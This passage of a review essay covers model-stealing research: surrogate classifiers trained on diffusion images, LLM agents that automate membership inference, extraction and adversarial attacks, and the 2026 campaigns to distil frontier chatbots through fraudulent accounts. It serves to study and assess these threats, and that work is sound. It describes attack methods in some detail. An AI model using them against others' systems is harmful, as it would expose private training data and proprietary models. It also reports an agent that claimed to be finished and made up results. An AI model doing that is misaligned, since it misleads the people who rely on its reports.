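PET shows that the method does not depend on the generator having seen the exact images. But almost every image generator has seen many cats, dogs and birds, so PET provides little evidence about unfamiliar subjects. The test is also small, because its frames come from only ten videos and frames from the same video look much alike. The paper does not report the target's own accuracy on PET. It also gives no result for a surrogate trained on real data, which did poorly because the dataset was so small. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how much accuracy the attacker lost by using generated images.

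### Two other ways to use a diffusion model

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, tried a simpler approach that relies more on the generator. They also assume the attacker knows the class names. The attacker prompts Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by each name to generate 200,000 images, then trains the surrogate on them with the class names as labels. None of this requires contact with the target. The attacker then sends the target a small, evenly spread selection of the images, once each, and continues training the surrogate on the answers.

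Thesia and Suthar's *DiMEx* (2026) puts more effort into choosing queries. It aims to avoid what they call the "cold start" of methods such as DFME, whose small generative network begins with random parameters and wastes thousands of queries on static. DiMEx also uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of a picture (here, 16,384 numbers) and decodes it into pixels. The attacker searches over these numbers for pictures on which the target's predictions are uncertain.

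The attacker measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its confidence vector, −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ. For a two-class model, the entropy is 0.33 at (0.9, 0.1) and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at (0.5, 0.5). A few thousand queries are too few to search 16,384 dimensions, so the attacker varies a handful of numbers and uses a fixed random matrix to turn them into the full set. After each query, the attacker uses a statistical model to estimate the entropy at untried points and choose where to look next. The attacker also generates slightly different pictures around each chosen point, so that the surrogate learns the shape of the boundary there rather than just a single point on it.

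The search needs confidence vectors. If the target returns only a single label, the entropy is zero for every picture, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Yet Thesia and Suthar report results for label-only access without explaining what the search maximised in that case. An attacker could perhaps look at how the labels vary within a cloud, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

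The CIFAR-10 results below are for different target models. Ye and colleagues' target had an accuracy of 88.7%, and Shi and colleagues' had 93.9%. DiMEx reports only agreement.

| Method | Queries | Labels only | Confidence vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (accuracy) | at least 62,500 | not reported separately | 82.6% |
| Shi and colleagues (accuracy) | 0 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| | 5,000 | 81.5% | 88.8% |
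| | 200,000 | 87.9% | not reported |
| Thesia and Suthar (agreement) | 2,000 | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| | 10,000 | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| | 100,000 | 83.1% | 88.5% |

DiMEx outperformed the other methods when queries were few. With 2,000 label-only queries on photographs of house numbers, its surrogate agreed with the target 52.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% for DFME and 45.2% for a method that queries the target with unrelated real photographs. By 100,000 queries, it still led on only one of the five datasets, the 100-class CIFAR-100, where it reached 59.4% and the best rival reached 55.0%. A good generator therefore seems to matter most at the start, and an attacker who can make many queries can do about as well without one.

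The simpler approach looks better than the elaborate one, at least on everyday objects. Shi and colleagues got 80.6% accuracy without sending a query, while DiMEx needed between 10,000 and 100,000 label-only queries to reach that level of agreement. The likely reason is that prompting with a class name gives the attacker pictures that are already labelled, whereas a DiMEx attacker learns only from images that the target has labelled.

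It is less certain how much either method improves on DFME, because DFME's results differ between the two papers. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the surrogate trained with DFME was 10.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 queries, no better than guessing. A surrogate with that accuracy could agree with a 93.9% accurate target on at most 16.6% of images. Thesia and Suthar report 25.1% agreement for DFME after only 2,000 queries. Their target started from parameters trained on a much larger set of photographs, which may have made it easier to copy. Whatever the reason, the size of each method's lead depends heavily on the set-up.

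### How much of the surrogate comes from the target

The 80.6% without queries is awkward for the claim that generated data make it easier to *steal* models. At that stage the surrogate is not a copy of anything. It is a classifier that somebody trained on generated pictures, and it would have turned out the same if the target had never existed. The 5,000 label-only queries then added less than one point. (One passage in the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but its detailed label-only results put the figure at 81.5%.)

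Shafran and colleagues had already made the general point in 2023, before these attacks existed. They studied attackers who mixed a few real samples with many unrelated ones. In some experiments, they altered the target so that it answered normally on data like its training data but used a decoy model with different decision boundaries for everything else. The unrelated samples then stopped helping, and success depended on how much data like the target's the attacker already had. An attacker with such data mostly used the target to label it, and could often have bought the labels elsewhere for a similar price. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the practical threat from extraction is often exaggerated.

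Shafran and colleagues thought an attacker would have to collect data of roughly the right kind, but a generator can now supply it. The generated data also come with labels, since an attacker who asks for a cat already has the label "cat". This strengthens the other half of their argument, because the attacker has even less use for the target's answers.

In the method of Ye and colleagues, for example, the attacker discards every generated image that the target does not assign to the requested class, so the remaining images all keep the label the attacker first gave them. The attacker uses the target's answers to choose which images to keep and how much noise to add, but never to correct a label. Ye and colleagues argue that the remaining images still reflect the target, since its mistakes determine which images are missing. That is true, but it is an indirect way to learn about those mistakes.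 An attacker who wanted the surrogate to repeat them would keep the misclassified images and train it on the target's wrong labels.

The melanoma results show roughly how many mistakes the models share, because with two classes this can be calculated from each model's accuracy and how often they agree. The target was wrong on 7.7% of the test images. The surrogate trained on generated data made the same mistake on 3.4% of the test images, or 44% of the target's mistakes. The surrogate trained on the real data repeated 64%. Some overlap is normal even for unrelated models, because certain photographs are hard for any classifier. The surrogate trained on generated data would do the target's job almost as well, but it is less useful for predicting the target's mistakes.

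Querying the target improves the surrogate more if the target returns confidence vectors instead of only labels. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, 5,000 confidence vectors raised the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.6% to 88.8%, while 5,000 labels raised it to 81.5%. A vector that gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.35 to "dog" shows how the target divides its confidence between classes, which the attacker could not have got from the prompt. Queries also help more when the classes are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate was 45.5% accurate without queries, 60.5% after 150,000 labels and 72.3% after 150,000 confidence vectors, compared with 79.9% for the target.

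The same difference appears when an attacker uses the surrogate to prepare an attack on the target. Shi and colleagues made tiny changes to CIFAR-10 images so that the surrogate misclassified them, then tested those images on the target. Their best method fooled the target 71% of the time when the surrogate was trained on 150,000 labels, and almost 99% of the time when it was trained on confidence vectors.

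Generated pictures can clearly replace real ones for training a decent classifier of common objects. This is a problem for a company that sells such a classifier, mainly because a competitor can now build one without querying the company's model. The evidence is weaker that generated pictures also help an outsider take something that only the target has, and the benefit depends on what the target returns. They clearly help when it returns full confidence vectors, but they add very little when it returns labels on a familiar subject. To measure how much they help, researchers would have to report how well the surrogate performs before the first query, as Shi and colleagues did and Ye and colleagues did not.

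### Specialised subjects

An outsider has the most to gain from attacking a model when image generators cover its subject poorly, as with rare skin diseases, because the prompt used to make a picture is then a poor substitute for the target's answer. But the generator is also less likely to produce useful pictures of those subjects.

The melanoma classifier is the closest that Ye and colleagues come to this case, but it supports them less strongly than it first appears to. The surrogate scored 90.1%, only 2.2 points below the target, after the attacker added noisy copies of the generated images and let the target check them. Without that augmentation, the surrogate scored 81.6%, slightly less than the 82.3% from one trained on static. (Ye and colleagues do not say how many noise images they used, so the comparison is rough.) Generated pictures of skin lesions alone were apparently no more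 useful than random pixels for this classifier, whereas on CIFAR-10 generated images alone beat static by 29 points.

This probably has more to do with the test than with melanoma. The images are 32 pixels wide and there are only two classes, so a surrogate may do well using colour and contrast alone. The dataset has also been public since 2022, so the generator could have been trained on it. A seven-class classifier that works on full-size photographs would be a much harder target, and the 90.1% does little to predict how well an attack on it would work.

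The other two studies don't fill the gap. Thesia and Suthar say they developed DiMEx because attackers cannot find public substitutes for medical and industrial images, but they tested it on house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects. Shi and colleagues used CIFAR and subsets of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their narrowest subjects were things like fruit, where the surrogate scored 62.4% after 130 label-only queries, compared with 78.5% for the target.

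An attacker would get some warning if a generator couldn't produce the images needed. In the first step of the method by Ye and colleagues, the target checks each generated image, and if it rejects nearly all the supposed examples of a rare disease, the generator probably can't draw that disease. Acceptance is weaker evidence that it can. A classifier assigns every input, even static, to one of its classes, so an image that the target accepts as a rare disease may show nothing like it.

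Real data may be easier to get than the case for generators implies. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) tested attackers who had unlabelled medical images from another source and could send only a limited number of queries, each returning just a label. It found that they could copy medical-imaging models. Its own method, which learns from the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones, did better than earlier attacks. These attackers are not complete outsiders, but they are realistic because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, a thief who wants a model for his own use usually has data he wants it to label. A rival clinic that hoped to copy the hospital's classifier would have photographs of its own patients and little reason to generate any.

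## The case that AI agents remove the need for expertise

A rival clinic with photographs of its own patients would still need someone who can carry out the attack. That person has to pick the data for a surrogate or shadow model, choose a network that can imitate the target, and decide how long to train it and on how many images. Five datasets, four network designs and four settings with five possible values each give 5 × 4 × 5⁴ = 12,500 combinations, and a novice has little idea which to try first.

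In *AttackPilot*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that a language-model agent can make these choices for people who lack the expertise. They have in mind owners, auditors and regulators who want to know how much a model leaks, but the argument applies equally to a thief. In 2026, two other teams used agents to design attacks that specialists had not come up with.

### Running known attacks

AttackPilot consists of a controller and several attack agents. The user describes the target in a few words, such as "an age prediction task", and gives its address and the format of its inputs and outputs. The controller determines which attacks are possible, starts a separate agent for each, and waits until all have finished. Besides extraction, membership inference and inversion, the system can run attribute inference, which tries to infer a trait of an input that the target was not meant to predict.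 For example, a model that estimates age may also encode a person's gender. This attack needs a service that returns the model's internal representation of an image.

An attack agent chooses from a fixed set of actions. It can list files, check which settings a script needs, choose a dataset, choose a network, set the training parameters, run the script and write a report in plain language. Wu and colleagues supplied a working script for each attack, so the agent doesn't write the attack itself. They also wrote guidelines for each choice. For membership inference, for example, they recommend starting with a small training set, because the difference between members and non-members is clearer in a shadow model that overfits.

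Wu and colleagues trained the 20 target image classifiers themselves, using five public datasets and four network designs. With GPT-4o as the language model, the system completed every possible attack on every target in all five runs. The average run took 27 steps and 17 minutes and cost 63 cents. They gave the same scripts and data to a single general-purpose agent from MLAgentBench, a test of machine-learning research skills, and it completed only 26.3% of its runs. It sometimes said it was finished before it had attacked anything, and sometimes made up the results.

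They also compared AttackPilot with a human expert. The table gives averages over the targets.

| Attack | Measure | AttackPilot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Extraction | surrogate's accuracy | 52.0% | 49.2% |
| Attribute inference | accuracy | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Inversion | mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0520 | 0.0513 |

The expert used ML-Doctor, an existing toolkit for these attacks, with its default settings. They knew how each target had been trained and copied those settings, but did not tune anything for individual targets because that would have taken a lot of work and made the cost hard to measure. AttackPilot's guidelines called for a stronger network and longer training in extraction, which probably explains why it did better there. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can match a competent person running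 standard software, but not what a specialist could do with a week on one target.

ML-Doctor also shows that researchers had packaged much of the expertise as software before agents came along. An agent adds the ability to choose settings and recover from errors, which helps more with some attacks than others. It seems to help almost not at all with inversion. Wu and colleagues ran AttackPilot with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average error was 0.0520 with all three, presumably because the script carried out nearly all of the attack.

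### How much the researchers supplied

Wu and colleagues tested the parts of their design by adding them to the MLAgentBench agent one at a time. Giving each attack its own agent raised the completion rate from 26.3% to 78.0%, mainly because a single agent lost track of its task after a long series of errors. But the separate agents still chose datasets and settings more or less at random. Against one face classifier, their surrogate was 20.5% accurate, compared with 51.8% for the full system. The improvement came from a menu of actions, with guidelines, that specialists had written. Users of AttackPilot need little expertise because they rely on what those specialists built into the system.

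The targets were also easy to attack. Wu and colleagues trained each one for 300 passes over only 3,000 or 5,000 images, which encourages overfitting and so makes membership inference easier. They split every dataset between the targets and the attacker, so the agent always had data from the same source as the target's and only had to recognise which of five datasets the target used. To attack the hospital's classifier, an agent would first have to find photographs of skin. It could perhaps get them from an image generator, as Ye and colleagues did, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

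One experiment made the task harder by limiting the agent to 3,000 queries. The agent could use an additional tool that ranks images by how much a model is likely to learn from them. This raised the surrogate's accuracy from 34.8% to 42.0% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and by one to two percentage points on the other four datasets. Here too, the agent was applying an idea that the researchers had provided.

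The choice of language model mattered more in 2024 than it does now. Two older open models, Mixtral and Llama 3.1, invented unavailable actions and tended to repeat a single action until they ran out of steps. DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model, succeeded against 18 of the 20 targets, so attackers no longer need a provider that could monitor them.

### Inventing new signals

Wu and colleagues wanted an agent only to match known attacks. Two papers from 2026 describe systems meant to beat them, both called AutoMIA (MIA stands for membership inference attack). Both systems search for better signals, which are formulas that turn the target model's output into a score for whether an example was in its training data. For a classifier, the simplest signal is its confidence in the correct label.

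The first paper, *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, March 2026), mainly targets language models that return only text. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document and compares the model's continuation with the real one. If the two are suspiciously similar, the document was probably in the training data. The best signal humans had designed for this counts the short word sequences that the two texts share.

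The system works in a loop to find better signals. An agent called the explorer proposes a new idea in ordinary language, and another agent compares it with earlier attempts and sends it back if it is too similar. The exploiter agent tries to improve a signal that already works. A programmer agent turns each proposal into code, which the system runs on documents whose membership is known, and an analyser records what worked. Everything goes into a shared database that the agents consult before their next proposal.

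The exploiter picks a signal to improve with probability proportional to the signal's AUC minus 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. A signal with an AUC of 0.70 is therefore twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.60. Each search ended after 100 proposals. Tran and colleagues then checked the best-scoring signal's code by hand and measured the signal on a separate set of documents. The table compares it with the human design and with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system in which a language model edits programs directly.

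| Target | Documents | AUC: human | AUC: OpenEvolve | AUC: AutoMIA (March) | TPR at 1% FPR: human | TPR at 1% FPR: AutoMIA (March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | scientific preprints | 0.547 | 0.593 | 0.730 | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| | computer code | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.750 | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| | medical papers | 0.689 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| OPT 7B | scientific preprints | 0.542 | 0.597 | 0.713 | 2.0% | 9.2% |
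| | computer code | 0.620 | 0.609 | 0.652 | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| | medical papers | 0.676 | 0.660 | 0.729 | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The gain of 0.18 on preprints is large for this field. Trying 100 formulas and keeping the luckiest does not fully explain it, because the test documents were new to the system. The best signals for preprints and medical papers used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. For code, the best signal was based on rare three-word sequences. The signal found on preprints also worked well on medical papers and mathematics, but not on code.

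Starting without the human design changed the agents' AUC by less than 0.01. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems could find attacks in areas where no human design exists. However, the underlying language model had probably been trained on much published work on membership inference, so even these searches may have drawn on what specialists had written.

To score proposals, the agents also needed documents already known to be members or non-members. Such documents are available for Pythia and OPT, which are research models. An outsider attacking a company's model usually has no such list, and having one would already give them part of the answer they want. They could run the search on a research model and hope that the signal transfers, but the result on code suggests that it may not.

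### Refining signals with more access

*AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) assumes an attacker with more access than an ordinary customer has. The attacker can see the target model's logits (the raw scores it gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities) but not its parameters. The targets are three open models that take both pictures and text.

Their loop is simpler. One agent proposes several signals per round, each as a short description with code. A program runs the code on logits it has already collected, so the attacker doesn't have to query the target again for every idea. A second agent reviews the scores, labels the signals strong or weak, and suggests where to look next. In the next round, the first agent receives these suggestions along with three strong and two weak signals from earlier rounds. Removing the second agent lowered the AUC in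 one test from 0.828 to 0.709.

After ten rounds, Liu and colleagues compared the results with about 20 handcrafted signals. The gain depended heavily on the target model. With texts of 64 tokens, the AUC against LLaMA-Adapter rose from 0.616 for the best handcrafted signal to 0.778, while against LLaVA it rose from 0.993 to 0.994. No handcrafted signal did well everywhere, and one that scored 0.993 on LLaVA scored 0.426 on LLaMA-Adapter, worse than guessing. Someone without experience would not know which to use, so an agent that finds a decent signal each time could help even where it doesn't beat the best existing one.

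The main comparison probably overstates the agent's performance, because the agent seems to have searched on the same examples that produced its final scores. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the agent searched on half the data and they scored the signals on the other half. The AUC of four of its five best signals fell by about 0.05, to around 0.74, and that of the fifth fell from 0.773 to 0.663. The signals reflected some quirks of the examples used in the search, but also patterns that held in the other half.

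A bigger problem is that the benchmark's members and non-members differ in more than whether the target was trained on them. In the text portion, GPT-4 wrote all the non-members, so a signal can score well by detecting GPT-4's style. In one of the two image sets, the non-members are DALL·E images, and in the other they are photographs uploaded after the members were collected. Tran and colleagues used the same image sets in part of their work, and included a classifier that sees only the images and never queries the target. Its AUC was 0.796 on the first set and 0.944 on the second, higher than that of any signal either team's agents found on those sets. Results on these images therefore can't show how much of the agents' success came from the target's memory of its training data.

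Liu and colleagues tried to remove this problem with a fairer test on OLMo 3, a language model with published training data. They took 500 members and 500 non-members from the same source and cut them to the same length. The agent's best signal had an AUC of 0.723, compared with 0.716 for the best handcrafted one. At a 5% false-positive rate, the agent's signal identified 24.0% of the members and the handcrafted one 21.6%, a difference of 12 documents. The samples are small enough that each AUC has a standard error of about 0.016, so the lead could easily be chance. The test is therefore weak evidence that the agent outperformed the specialists, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as a clear advantage.

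The evidence that agents can invent better attacks therefore rests mainly on the March paper's results for language models that return only text. Those results come from a separate test set and show a much larger improvement. However, unlike the tables for images, the main tables for these results do not include a classifier that ignores the target.

### Defended models and untidy code

AttackPilot's scripts worked from the start, and its targets had no defences apart from the query limit. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues asked the agent to attack image classifiers that had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes meant to make a classifier mislabel them. The supplied script cut one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.0%, and the agent cut it to 7.1% by tuning the script's settings. When the agent tried to rewrite the script as a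 more advanced attack, it failed and introduced many bugs.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of work on a larger scale. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences against adversarial examples and found 211 distinct ones with published code. They got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave them 51 working defences because some papers had several versions. They added 24 from a self-study course, for which Google researchers had rewritten published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and may change each pixel only slightly. The attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half.

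Breaking these defences is a good test of whether an agent can replace a specialist, because specialists do exactly this work and publish papers about it. However, it is not one of the three attacks on a model's data or behaviour, and it gives the attacker white-box access. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the same four steps as a human attacker.

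1. It gets the defended classifier to run on a single image.
2. It rewrites the classifier so that it can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make a mistake more likely.
3. It changes the image by one step in that direction, to check that the direction is useful.
4. It repeats this in many small steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

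The agents got stuck on old or badly documented code more often than on a lack of published knowledge. Giving them the paper that explained how to break a defence did not help much. None of them broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. An experienced programmer would find the old version annoying but manageable.

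Stronger models did better within months. The conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), reports that several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course versions. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, more than twice as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two had similar results on the course versions, at 79% and 75%. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the figure for real defences would probably be higher today.

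The gap between tidy and untidy code also matters for AttackPilot's results. Its scripts, labelled datasets and purpose-built services resemble the course exercises more than the research code. The completion rate was 100% in that setting, but it could be much lower against a commercial service that nobody has prepared for the agent.

### Novices, attackers and auditors

None of these studies had novices use an agent. Wu and colleagues read AttackPilot's reports themselves, found them accurate, and left a trial with non-experts to future work. A direct test would give one group of novices the agent and another group only ML-Doctor, then compare how well their attacks worked. Until someone runs that test, the claim that agents remove the need for expertise is an inference from how well agents perform when experts set them up.

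A novice would also struggle to tell whether an attack had worked. He can test a surrogate on a few labelled images of his own, but he cannot test his guesses about which records were in the training data. The MLAgentBench agent sometimes reported accuracy figures it had never measured. AttackPilot reduced such errors by keeping a record of important information, but a specialist would be much more likely to notice any that remained.

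The same agents should help owners audit their models, and owners have several advantages. A hospital knows which photographs it used to train its classifier, so it has the labelled members that both versions of AutoMIA need. It can also see the logits and query the model as often as it likes. Liu and colleagues say their assumptions about access suit an internal audit well. At 63 cents a run, the hospital could test every new version before release, although a good result from AttackPilot would only rule out the standard attacks in its scripts.

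Attackers can benefit from the same work. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make it easier to find stronger attacks on models already in use. Wu and colleagues said they would review everyone who asked for AttackPilot's code, while both AutoMIA teams put theirs online. Reviewing requests may stop novices, the people such agents are supposed to turn into attackers, but the AttackPilot paper describes the design in enough detail that a capable programmer could build something similar.

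## The copying of leading language models: the developers' case and its critics

The best-known accusations of model copying involve few novices. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported campaigns to copy their language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic named Chinese rivals that employ many specialists. People disagree about how much time and money these firms save by training on an American model's answers, and about whether doing so is wrong.

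### From prompts to a copy

To distil a language model, the copier assembles prompts that require the skill he wants to copy, perhaps 100,000 programming problems. He sends them to the target model and stores the answers. Some are wrong, so he filters them, for example by running each program to see whether it works. He then trains his own model on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers. That model has usually already learned to write from a large body of text, and the pairs mostly teach it how to tackle a certain kind of problem.

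Training raises the probability that the surrogate assigns to each token of the target's answer. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, yₘ, it minimises −Σ ln S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where S is the surrogate's probability. If training raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.6, the amount that token adds to the sum falls from 3.0 to 0.5.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who named distillation in 2015, trained the student model on the teacher model's full list of probabilities. A chatbot's customer generally gets only text. Each token is a single draw from the target's list, so one answer reveals little about the other words the target might have chosen. Over many draws, the average loss per token is H(T) + KL(T‖S), where T is the target's distribution and S is the surrogate's. The entropy H(T) doesn't depend on the surrogate, so the loss is lowest when S matches T. Text is therefore enough in principle,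 but the copier needs many more answers than with the full list.

Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this transcript is more useful to a copier than the answer. A copier who has only the answer to a maths problem could let his model try the problem repeatedly and reward it when it gets the answer right. But if the solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one attempt in 1,000 will succeed. A transcript supplies all ten steps, along with the checks and the abandoned approaches. OpenAI and some other developers therefore hide most of the transcript from customers.

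The copier can also use the target as a grader. The copier's model writes several answers to a question, the target scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require any answers written by the target. People call all of these methods distillation, which makes it hard to compare accusations.

### The generator, the target and the copy

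Copying a language model involves one generative model as the target and another as the copy, and a generative model may also write the prompts. In Stanford University's Alpaca project (2023), the target wrote them. Researchers showed an OpenAI model 175 hand-written tasks, had it produce 52,000 new ones with answers, and trained a small model from Meta on the results. The data cost less than $500.

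The developers have disclosed little about who or what wrote the prompts in the recent campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. That suggests software generated them, though a simple template would be enough. In another case, people seem to have written the prompts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites a later Anthropic report, from September 2026, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

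A generator therefore seems less important here than in the attacks on classifiers. Someone copying the hospital's classifier has trouble finding photographs to send, while questions for a chatbot are easy to find. Good answers are scarce, but the target chatbot generates them.

### The reports of February 2026

Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model. Google called this intellectual property theft and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

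In a letter of 12 February to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had surprised the industry a year earlier, of distilling American models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* quotes its complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. In passages printed by The News, OpenAI also claims that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developed ways around its access restrictions, and that employees wrote code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

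Anthropic published the most detail, on 23 February. It said three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Main basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, graded answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | request metadata traced to individual researchers |
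| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, image analysis | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four fifths | agentic coding and the use of software tools | metadata, infrastructure and timing |

DeepSeek is the most famous of the three but had by far the smallest share. In some prompts, it asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce transcripts for training.

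Anthropic gives two reasons why the public should care about its commercial loss. The first is safety. American developers train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks a copy is unlikely to keep those refusals. This is plausible, since a copier chooses which answers to train on and can leave out refusals. But any developer can release a model without safeguards, so the argument depends on how much dangerous capability copying adds beyond what the copier could have built independently.

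The second reason concerns American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Observers have taken the rapid progress of Chinese models as a sign that the limits don't work. Anthropic replies that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities copied from American models, and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported the limits, which is a reason to want independent evidence for its claims.

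### OpenAI's report of September 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to obtain what the company calls protected reasoning, the internal record a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI does not sell this record. The company says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

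The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four each. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted that activity by 28 July.

This is tiny compared with the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's report, although each transcript would be worth more than an ordinary answer. OpenAI said the requests were "not necessarily successful" but, as Tom's Hardware notes, gave no success rate, did not name the models concerned, and did not say how many of the users it linked to Moonshot. OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, and attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. Independent researchers were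 testing related weaknesses in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July, so some of the suspicious requests may not have come from a rival.

### What is documented and what is attributed

The developers have good records of the accounts and prompts, because everything passed through their own systems. They cannot see what a firm did with the answers. It might have trained a model on them or used them to test its own model, or its engineers might just like Claude for programming. Anthropic's best evidence on this point concerns MiniMax. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, though an enthusiastic customer might have done the same.

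Linking an account to a company takes another inference. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and lists the kinds of evidence behind them, including internet addresses and reports from other companies that saw the same actors. It hasn't published the evidence itself, so outsiders have to take the company's word. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration. The letter supports the charge against DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek. For its September report, OpenAI offered no technical evidence linking the activity to Moonshot. It declined to share more "for security reasons", according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

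The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI went further than the companies in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. The agencies claimed that the firms had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

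Parts of the advisory are careless, though the agencies presumably have sources that the companies lack. It lists 12 American models that it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a month later. DeepSeek had released R1 that January. It kept updating both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean later versions, but the two American models still came out after the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which can be distilled without a fraudulent account because OpenAI lets anyone download it and build on it for free.

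Some of the best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents for an article that The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in November 2026. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller models in the company's Qwen family. The paper confirms that researchers at one of the accused firms used the practice and saw no need to hide it, but it doesn't confirm the scale that the agencies allege.

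The firms have said little in public. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's letter. When *Nature* published their paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had already stated that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text. Mahmood, a policy analyst who testified to the House committee in April 2026, called R1 the product of a distillation attack and cited a DeepSeek paper on the use of external data as support. This support is weak, because external data could mean many things. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

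### Whether "attack" is the right word

China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic partly agrees. In its own report, it calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that developers routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones, but it objects to distilling someone else's model without permission.

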